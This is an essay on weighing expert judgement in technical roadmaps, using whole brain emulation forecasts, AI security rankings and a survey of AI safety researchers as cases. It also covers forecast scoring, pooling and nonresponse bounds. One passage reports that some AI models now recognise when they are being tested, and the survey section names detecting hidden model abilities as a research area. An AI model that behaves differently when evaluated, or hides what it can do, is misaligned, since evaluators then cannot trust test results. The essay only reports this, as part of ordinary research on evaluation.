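# Weighing expert judgement in technical feasibility roadmaps for AI safety

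## What a feasibility roadmap asks of experts

A technology roadmap lays out, along a timeline, the technologies an organisation needs to reach a goal. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, traces the method to Motorola, which developed it in the 1970s to keep its research in step with its products. The first roadmap Motorola published was for car radios. The semiconductor industry followed in 1992 with a roadmap for the whole sector, and there are now more than 2,000 public examples, in fields from energy to pure science. Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola when the method took shape, described a roadmap as a look at the future of a field "composed from the collective knowledge and imagination of the brightest drivers of change". Roadmaps have relied on expert opinion from the start, and organisations still usually gather it in workshops.

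Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now write similar plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, took shape around a two-day meeting in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. These researchers often have a harder problem than Motorola did, because Motorola knew that a better car radio was possible. A feasibility roadmap sets out which capabilities a technical goal requires, in what order, and whether and when anyone can achieve them. The people writing it do not yet know whether the goal is achievable.

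In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a neuroscience roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it that behaves in essentially the same way. They broke the goal into capabilities (scanning, turning the scans into a model, and simulating the model), set milestones on the way to a human emulation, such as emulating a worm and then a mouse, and listed the plan's assumptions. One is that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which nothing needs to be modelled. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. The existence of such a level is a feasibility assumption, meaning a claim about what will work or what it will take that a roadmap adopts before anyone has tested it.

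Sandberg and Bostrom took a rule for claims about unbuilt technology from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Under his "falsifiable design", the designers must list what no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty, and a proposal without that list deserves no credence in any important decision. The rule is good, but it does not remove the need for judgement, because the experiments take years and roadmap authors need a working answer before they start, at least to decide which experiments to run first. So they ask people who know the neighbouring science. Expert elicitation is any organised way of doing this, and according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), its primary use is to estimate probabilities where no data are available.

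There is a good case for eliciting expert judgement, because roadmap authors have to fill gaps in the evidence whether or not they ask experts. For example, an author who wants to estimate how large a computer a brain emulation needs must first choose a level of detail. Without experts, the author makes that choice alone, often without mentioning it. An elicited answer at least has a date, a wording and people behind it, which gives critics something specific to challenge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defends publishing exact figures, even shaky ones, because they let experts find precisely where they disagree. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that high-stakes fields, including nuclear regulation, treat structured elicitation as standard practice.

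Sandberg and Bostrom defended their own approach by arguing that weak methods are better than ignoring the issue when the stakes may be very high. This justifies consulting experts, but it doesn't make their answers reliable, and the conditions for getting good answers about AI are poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists obstacles including the cost of elicitation, the scarcity of experts, and the lack of people who know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur.

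### Three jobs for an expert's answer

Authors use expert answers to choose a technical route, to supply a number to a model, or to rank research directions for funding.

- **Route.** Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on brain models of middling detail after an informal poll at their 2007 workshop.
- **Number.** Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated for Murray and colleagues how far AI of a given skill would raise the success rate, and the other ingredients, of ransomware attacks on smaller firms.
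- **Ranking.** For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, more than 20 leaders and specialists scored projects for protecting AI systems by importance and by cost-effectiveness.

The jobs differ in how an expert's answer could be shown to be wrong. A numerical estimate can be checked against later events, since investigators can count attacks, however imperfectly. A wrong choice of route can stay hidden for longer, because the roadmap estimates costs and dates only for the chosen route. No later event could show whether a ranking was right, such as those in Gekker and colleagues' exercise, where participants put a national AI deterrence strategy first for importance and an open hub of security resources first for cost-effectiveness. Critics can test only the claims behind a ranking, such as how many thefts of AI models a project would prevent for a given sum,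 and a bare ranking leaves those claims out.

### Stating, scoring and combining forecasts

A single date such as "about 2035" omits most of what a planner needs from an expert. A fuller answer is a probability distribution, often summarised by three points. If an expert gives 2029, 2035 and 2060 as the 5%, 50% and 95% points for the arrival of some method, they see a 5% chance that it arrives before 2029, an even chance that it arrives by 2035 (the median), and a 5% chance that it has not arrived by 2060. Murray and colleagues used a variant in which each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a percentage for how sure they were that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values.

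Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. When the forecaster estimates quantities, about nine in ten true values fall between the 5% and 95% points. Informativeness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is calibrated. An expert who gives every event the same middling probability may be calibrated and still be no help in deciding what to build.

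The Brier score takes account of both. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result; then average over the questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on five questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ada's forecast | Ada's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
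|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.240** | | **0.118** |

Ada is perfectly calibrated on this set, since three of the five events happened, but her score is barely better than a coin flip's. Ben could tell the likelier events from the less likely ones, and his score is about half of hers (lower is better). The score penalizes confident misses heavily. If Ben had put 100% on question 5, his score would have been 0.246, worse than Ada's. Five questions are also far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone whose 60% forecasts are exactly right will see exactly three events in five happen only about 35% of the time.

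Pooling means combining several people's answers into one. Suppose five experts estimate that a method will work in 4, 5, 6, 8 and 77 years. The median is 6, and the mean is 20, far above four of the five estimates. But the median would still be 6 if the last expert had said 9 or 900, so it loses whatever led that expert to answer 77. The median is often the sensible choice for a date, but for expected losses, where one rare disaster can outweigh many quiet years, discarding the high answer may discard most of the risk.

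### From an answer in a room to a recommendation

After the workshop poll, Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 4 to 6 of an eleven-level scale of detail. For each level they worked out how much processing power a human emulation would need and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it, assuming computing kept getting cheaper at its past rate. Their two estimates of that rate gave 2019 or 2042 for level 4, 2033 or 2068 for level 5, and 2044 or 2087 for level 6. From these figures they drew the conclusion, which they called rough, that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough (level 5, which tracks currents and voltages within each neuron).

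The "if" openly states one assumption, but the forecast also depends on others. On the slower price trend, the computer needed for level 5 arrives in 2068, or in about 2049 with a budget of a billion dollars. These dates cover only the computer, which is no use without the scans. A reader who remembers only "possible before 2050" has left out assumptions about neuroscience, prices and perhaps money that Sandberg and Bostrom stated.

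Disagreement among experts is easily lost even earlier, when a range of answers becomes a single working assumption. Workshops encourage this, since companies hold them partly to build consensus. According to Phaal, Motorola guarded against it by requiring a "minority report" with each consensus roadmap.

Combining experts' estimates can also hide uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculate yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and multiplying these values can understate the mean loss. For unbounded quantities, such as damage, the model uses a distribution with lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. In an invented example with *a* = 1, *m* = 2 and *b* = 27, the mean is 6, three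 times the best guess. For two independent quantities with these values, multiplying the best guesses gives 4, but the mean of the product is 36.

Murray and colleagues use simulation to preserve the spread in the experts' estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Each of the nine experts therefore accounts for about a ninth of the result. The simulated losses were so skewed that at least three quarters of them were smaller than the mean. Reporting only the mean would therefore give a very different impression of the experts' views than reporting only the median.

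Press reports can also distort experts' forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) corrected coverage of *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Several newspapers had implied that the group was once confident that a milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) would arrive in 2027. But when the scenario appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Newspapers had also compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. The median falls after the most likely year in a distribution with a long tail of late dates, so the comparison made the change look larger than it was. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

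Judgement entered the forecast twice, first in the model's parameters and then in corrections to its output. Lifland's own median for one milestone, which the group calls Automated Coder, was about a year and a half later than the model's date. For AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, Lifland's median was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

### Four questions to put to an answer

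The weight a roadmap can give an expert's answer depends on who the expert is, which options the organisers offered, whether earlier answers of that kind came true, and what other sources the roadmap's author could have consulted.

For the ransomware estimates, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and nine accepted, so the panel consists of people with the time and inclination to take part. Who organises the exercise also matters. Employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, helped design the interviews and workshop for Gekker and colleagues, and specifications for security testing came second in the cost-effectiveness ranking. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from this recommendation and others, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the authors, had independent reviewers check the method for bias.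 None of this shows that Irregular's interest affected the ranking, but it makes a second ranking by people without that stake worth having. The pool of experts is also small. Omer Nevo of Irregular and Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote both papers, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between papers with no authors in common.

The organisers gave specialists the model's starting figures, which describe a world without useful AI, to check. Murray and colleagues worry that seeing these figures pulled the specialists' judgement towards them. An author could avoid this by having several experts each build a model from scratch, but that would take more resources.

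Experts have no track record to check on this question, because no data yet link a score on an AI test to a change in real attacks. This is normal for forecasts about advanced AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that AI researchers lack forecasting expertise, that skilled forecasters lack AI expertise, and that no evidence settles whose answers should count for more on AGI. A good record can also mislead. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, but the semiconductor industry's roadmaps then adopted it as their baseline, and firms invested to keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that comes true in this way shows that an industry can coordinate, but it is only weak evidence that the same experts could predict when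 something outside their control will happen.

In the ransomware case, the alternative to asking experts would be a controlled trial that compares attackers with and without AI help. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials where possible. But trials are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one on state-backed spies, and the model is meant to cover AI systems that don't exist yet, which a trial can't measure. So they relied on experts, published the numbers, and advised against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

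## Workshop polls: the brain emulation roadmap

Murray and colleagues published the numbers their experts gave. Hardly any numbers remain from the poll behind the brain emulation roadmap, but its answer has remained in use longer.

On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on copying a human brain in software. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name. They included neuroscientists, specialists in scanning and computing, two nanotechnologists (Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas), an economist (Robin Hanson) and a few philosophers, among them Toby Ord. The participants received a white paper, and the roadmap combines that paper with what they added before, during and after the meeting.

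### Eleven levels of detail

The central question was how much of a brain a software copy has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outward results as the original, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal cause and effect. To emulate an old games console, a programmer copies the contents of its memory and the rules by which its processor changes them. The programmer can ignore the electrons, because small variations in the current leave the bits unchanged. In a turbulent fluid, however, predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones too. The roadmap assumes that the brain is like the console, but nobody knew in 2007 whether that was true, or how fine the detail would have to be.

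During the workshop, participant John Fiala introduced a scale for discussing this. The roadmap's version has eleven levels, ordered from coarsest to finest. From level 4 to level 10, each level tracks everything the previous one does and more. The last column gives the roadmap's estimate of the computing speed needed to emulate one human brain in real time, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second).

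| Level | Name | What the model tracks | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | no estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | When neurons fire, and the state of their connections | 10¹⁸ |
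| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within neurons | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes sit | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |
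| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate |

Coarse models need little computing but a great deal of understanding, since somebody has to work out what each region of the brain computes. Fine models rely on basic mechanics, which is already well understood, but they need more computing.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the consensus in the informal poll "appeared to be level 4-6". Two people were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others suspected that an emulation would need elements of level 8 or 9, at least at first. The group also agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom said they were open to finer levels.

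### What the record leaves out

The roadmap doesn't report how many people voted. Given the four dissenters, the majority was eleven of fifteen (73%) if all thirteen guests and both authors voted, but six of ten (60%) if only ten people did. The roadmap also doesn't make clear whether a philosopher's vote counted as much as a neuroscientist's.

The question's wording is also missing, which matters more because what is "required" depends on the purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom list several standards of success, including, from easiest to hardest, an emulation that shows basic brain activity such as sleep, one that behaves and learns as humans in general do, and one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills. Fiala thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. Other participants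 put the minimum for an individual at level 5. The record of the poll merges minimums, probable needs and answers about a particular standard into one range.

It is also unclear whether the voters had the first emulation in mind or a mature one. The two people who mentioned levels 8 and 9 drew this distinction, and expected that levels 4 and 5 would be enough for most of the work once researchers understood the basics. But Sandberg and Bostrom say they are mainly concerned with when emulation will first be achieved, and that early emulations may need more detail than later ones because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out. So the two dissenters were addressing the roadmap's main question, while some of the majority may not have been.

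The record contains no probabilities, so a participant who said "level 5" may have been 90% sure or 30% sure, and may have thought it quite likely that no level would work. Participants also answered on a ready-made scale, which may have pulled their answers towards its middle.

The poll was defensible for its original purpose, since it took little effort and helped decide where to look first. Sandberg and Bostrom published computing needs for levels 3 to 10, so a reader who disagrees with the majority can look up another level. In keeping with their call for falsifiable design, they also proposed a test in which researchers build a model at the finest level possible, coarsen it step by step, and see when its behaviour changes.

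### What one level is worth

With the roadmap's table it is easy to work out how much depends on the poll. Its dates for an affordable computer rest on two price trends. On the slower one, taken from ordinary computers, the speed a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years. On the faster one, taken from supercomputers, it grows tenfold every 3.7 years. Level 6 needs 1,000 times the speed of level 5, which is three tenfold steps, so it arrives about 19 years later on the slower trend and 11 years later on the faster one. The same comparison for other levels gives:

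| If the required level is | Speed needed, compared with level 5 | Date on the slower trend | Date on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 million times less | 45 years earlier | 25 years earlier |
| 4 | 10,000 times less | 26 years earlier | 14 years earlier |
| 6 | 1,000 times more | 19 years later | 11 years later |
| 7 | 10,000 times more | 25 years later | 15 years later |
| 8 | 100,000 times more | 32 years later | 19 years later |

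The "consensus" of levels 4 to 6 covers a ten-million-fold range in computing power and, on the slower trend, 45 years. The steps between levels are also uneven. Level 7 requires ten times as much computing power as level 6, but level 10 requires ten trillion times as much as level 9, so an average of several people's levels has no clear meaning.

Seventeen years later, there was enough evidence to check the trends. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the roadmap, notes that the supercomputer El Capitan exceeded 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2024 and that such machines typically cost about $600 million. On the slower trend, a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2042, and $600 million would buy it 18 years earlier, in 2024. On the faster trend, $600 million would have bought that speed in about 2009. The slower trend was very accurate,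 at least for this kind of computer. Clusters for training AI, which use less precise arithmetic, have far higher peak speeds.

On the trend that held up, even a billion-dollar project would get a computer able to run a level 5 emulation only just in time for the roadmap's mid-century forecast, and it would have to wait until 2068 if level 6 is necessary. Nobody has been able to check which level is necessary the way they could check the trends.

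### From a poll to a probability

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the workshop's range into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model is a simulation with repeated random draws, like the one Murray and colleagues ran for ransomware losses. Each of the 100,000 runs went roughly like this:

1. Draw a required level from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, in line with the workshop consensus, with a variance of one level. Look up the computing it needs in the roadmap.
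2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing that follows past data and eventually levels off. Together these give the year in which the project can afford its computer.
3. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins. Then draw the time that scanning takes (ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten) and the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model (a standard deviation of 30 years).
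4. Take the latest of the three dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience.

Emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the model runs in which it arrives at all, before 2053 in a quarter of them and before 2080 in three quarters. It is easy to quote these dates without that condition. In a fifth of all runs, computers never become fast enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064 across all runs is about 40%. Even that is too high, because the model leaves out the possibility that brains are not computable, or that scans cannot capture what matters. Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability of this.

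The variance of one level did not come from the poll. If the distribution is a bell curve centred on level 5, the chance of needing level 8 or finer is about one in 160, and it rises only to one in 44 if the centre lies halfway between levels 5 and 6. Yet two people out of at most fifteen at the workshop thought that elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The comparison is rough because they had only parts of the emulation in mind, but the model allows for much less uncertainty than the participants expressed, even though it relies on their judgement.

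A finer level would also require more from the scanner, but the model leaves this out. Sandberg describes the times for scanning and neuroscience without tying them to the level, so a run that draws level 7 gets a more expensive computer but the same scanning project. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the usual way to map the connections between neurons, captures very little about which molecules are present, and levels 6 and 7 consist of that information.

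Other choices moved the date even further. When Sandberg used a different set of data on past computing, emulation never arrived in 51% of the runs. The median among the rest was 2059, so the chance of having emulation by then was only about one in four. With a plain exponential curve for computing, which never levels off but rises more slowly in the coming decades, the median moved to 2115. He wrote that the alternatives do not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his main conclusion, that emulation could go from negligible to very important within a few decades, but hard to accept for the median, which differs by 56 years between these two alternatives.

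Sandberg advised readers to be very skeptical of the predictions and described the model as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses". The model is good for showing what follows from each guess. Computing came last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, society gets plenty of warning, because researchers will emulate small animals long before they have enough computing power to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could be sudden, with computers already fast enough to run many copies. Knowing which technology is likely to come last is more useful to a planner than the date, but it also depends on the level of detail required, since a coarse level makes it less likely that computing comes last.

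### Why AI safety researchers came back to it

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned AI mainly as a technology that might overtake emulation. By 2023 some people saw emulation as a way to make AI less dangerous. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire to which the institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers. The argument is that an emulation would be software with human values because it is a copy of a human brain. If developed in time, it might lower the risk from AGI whose goals conflict with ours. Speeding up a protective technology relative to a dangerous one is called differential technology development.

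Foresight Institute lists three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not come too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and that effort must not create new dangers. The third was already in dispute, since better neuroscience might help people build AGI without making it safer. The second is a question of feasibility, and the speakers' answers varied a lot. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, with a scan that would take a year and cost under $100 million. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. Glia are also missing from the eleven levels from 2007, so a voter who thought them essential had no obvious option.

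A later memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, is sceptical of the whole strategy. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulation coming afterwards. One emulation would need on the order of 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run at roughly human speed. The memo also questions the safety argument. If the rules by which an emulation's synapses change are slightly wrong, its emotions and personality could differ from the original person's, much as long-term drug use can change someone. Such an emulation is not obviously more trustworthy than an AI system that its developers have spent years testing. A supporter could reply that governments might agree to halt AGI development, which would give emulation time to catch up. The memo treats this as the best case for the strategy, but puts the chance of such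 a world, with emulations useful in it, at about 1%. That figure is one person's guess, but the argument about timing does not depend on it.

### What replaced the poll

Zanichelli and colleagues drew on long conversations with specialists and on published measurements. The project page for *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists 41 expert contributors, 24 curated datasets and a calculator that estimates the cost of an emulation project from inputs users can change. This approach still relies on expert judgement, but readers can see more of what the experts are judging.

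Cost is a good example. The cost of reconstructing one neuron, with all its connections, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse: $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing mistakes. Correction therefore costs $100–300 per neuron. If better software cut this to $10, the total would fall to under $1 billion plus imaging, and anyone who doubts that can dispute the $10 figure. The 2007 poll gave critics no comparable figures to examine.

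Measurements also contradicted an assumption that nobody had voted on. Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough memory to be affordable well before enough processing speed, so Sandberg left memory out of his model. But speed has since grown much faster than memory. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 and has about 540 times the memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

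The report does not settle which level of detail is required. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary, and they repeat the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS without narrowing it. They say experts hold very different views and only experiments can decide. The report does set a minimum for calling a model an emulation. In the version on its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish types of cell, and work at the speed at which neurons fire. This is close to level 4, the coarse end of the workshop's range, and a model that meets this definition may still be a poor copy.

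Computing estimates within a single level can vary widely. Modellers divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage. For level 5, the 2008 roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ compartments in the brain, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two cases, and the more detailed one has five compartments per neuron. The human brain would then need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, according to the memo on the AI transition. That is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for the same general kind of model, a difference of 18 years on the slower price trend. The choice of five is also a judgement. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and their source is a personal communication from one researcher.

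Neither of the two cases includes long-term learning, so an emulation built to either one could not form new memories. By the standards of the 2008 roadmap, it would fail to reproduce what humans in general can do, let alone a particular person. Emulations meant to serve as trustworthy colleagues would need a more demanding model than the ones behind these figures.

A larger vote would not have solved the problem. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists, in which 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But there was no clear consensus on which specific features or scales are critical, which is what the 2007 workshop had tried to decide.

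The people involved also overlap a good deal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Four of the thirteen guests from 2007 (Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth, Todd Huffman and Randal Koene) were at the 2023 meeting, which Sandberg co-chaired. Niccolò Zanichelli spoke there too, and the 2025 report acknowledges help from Sandberg and Hayworth. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article about the 2025 report, puts human emulation "a few decades away". This roughly agrees with the older forecasts, but the overlap makes it weak confirmation of them.

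Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding the answer in small animals. Researchers would record the activity of a worm, fly or young zebrafish, map the same animal's connections and molecules, build models with more and less detail, and see which details improve the predictions. Tests of this kind have begun. One of them, ZAPBench, measures how well models can use ten seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a zebrafish larva to predict the next 30 seconds. The obstacle is a lack of data, because no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best attempts cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's nervous system, even though a worm has only about 300 neurons and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986.

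### Votes for projects and a consensus text

Attendees at the 2023 workshop did vote, but on which project was most promising. They drew up the projects in working groups, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First place went to a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and proteins. Second was a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that researchers could emulate, then check that the copy had kept a memory. Third was a map of ways brain-computer interfaces might help AI safety.

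Such a vote has the merit of directing money, however little. But "most promising" can mean likely to succeed, important if it does, or a good use of $3,000, and the ranking does not show which the voters meant. The voters had also designed the projects themselves. Their choice is still encouraging, because the top two projects would produce evidence on questions that the 2007 group had settled by opinion.

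AI safety's own research agendas mostly do not estimate how likely a method is to work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the resulting text was meant to contain the points on which they broadly agreed. It covers assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use.

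*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions feasibility in passing, and in words rather than numbers. It describes secure ways of giving outside auditors access to AI systems as "known to be possible", and calls people's disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable". For methods of controlling advanced AI, it recommends that researchers try to quantify each promising strategy's probability of success, and gives as an example work at MIT on chains of oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. It also lists the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds, among the tools for assessing risk, though its contributors settled their own priorities through comments on a draft.

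The successor text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, comes closer to an assessment because it includes short notes on the advantages and challenges of a research area. For instance, tests of what AI models can do are almost universal, but it remains hard to predict a model's worst real-world behaviour from them, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. For protecting children from AI-generated abuse material, the contributors call the science "comparatively mature" and see standards and adoption as the main obstacle. A funder can infer that child protection needs regulators more than new methods. But two contributors could both accept "comparatively mature" while one thinks existing tools would stop 50% of the harm and the other 95%.

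Drafting by comment also hides disagreement. The 2025 text reports that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI, but for most priorities readers cannot tell how many contributors would have left them out. The Oxford poll has gaps, but it at least shows that four people disagreed with the majority, and in which direction.

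## Surveys of researchers and the problem of who answers

The Oxford poll left no count of votes, whereas a survey can put the same questions to hundreds of people separately and record every answer. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Expert Survey*, which covered research on the reliability and security of AI systems, to tell funders which lines of research would reduce risk most for the money. They published enough detail to show how much the result depends on who answered.

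### A ranking from 53 people

O'Brien, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and the co-authors divided the subject into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers they had picked as examples of work in each area. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them by agreeing or disagreeing, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements:

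- **Importance.** Solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses).
- **Tractability.** An extra $10 million or so over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

Only 53 people answered, about 10% of those invited. That is low but not unusual, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had a 15% response rate. The 53 gave 546 assessments, or about ten each and five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as whole-brain emulation and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Their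 omission does not mean they scored badly, because too few people rated them to know how they would have scored.

The top-ranked area was the study of how new abilities emerge as AI models grow. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5, and the four who rated its tractability gave it 4.25 on average, so its score was 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three had answered 3 ("neutral") instead of 5, the average importance would have been 4.33 and the score 18.42, and the area would have fallen from first to sixth. If that person had skipped the question, the area would have dropped out of the ranking.

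The sixth-ranked area, detecting abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings. The same change by one person would have lowered its score only from 18.59 to 18.06.

Averages of very few ratings tend to be extreme. Of the 76 areas that remained, eight had exactly three importance ratings, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Some of these areas may deserve their ranks, but chance alone would push areas with few ratings towards the top and bottom.

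The general pattern is more reliable than the exact order. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and two of those nine had 14 or more ratings with little disagreement. A funder could reasonably conclude that the respondents thought evaluation work was worth funding, but it is unclear whether other researchers would agree, because 462 people didn't answer.

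### How far off 52 out of 53 could be

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues call this optimism "a strong signal for well-resourced stakeholders" who might fund such research.

The test was easy to pass, though. If a respondent rated ten areas, and each independently had a 30% chance of getting 4 or more on both statements, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. One person's ratings are not independent, so the real chance would be somewhat lower, but a respondent could be doubtful about most areas and still count among the 52.

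The silent majority is a bigger problem. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. If a share *r* of those invited answered, and a share *p* of them said yes, the share of yeses among everyone invited lies between *rp* (all the others would have said no) and *rp* + (1 − *r*) (all the others would have said yes). For the 52 out of 53, this gives:

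- **Lowest:** 52 of 515, or 10.1%.
- **Highest:** 514 of 515, or 99.8%.

The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of only about four percentage points. It accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but assumes that people who didn't respond resemble those who did. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that election pollsters report a total margin of error that covers both sampling error and other errors, such as those from nonresponse.

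The true figure is unlikely to be near either end of the range. The lower end assumes that all 462 researchers who did not respond think none of the areas they know is both important and tractable, although most were invited because they had published in one. The upper end assumes that none of them is a pessimist, although one of the 53 who responded was. People also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their opinions. O'Brien and colleagues offered no payment and sent most of the invitations on 21 December, just before Christmas.

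It is more useful to ask how different the nonrespondents would have to be from the respondents to change the conclusion. A majority of those invited would be 258 people. The survey found 52 who named a promising area, so a majority would need another 206 of the 462 nonrespondents, or 45%. A reader who thinks that at least half of the nonrespondents would have named one can accept that most of those invited would have done so, but not that 98% would have.

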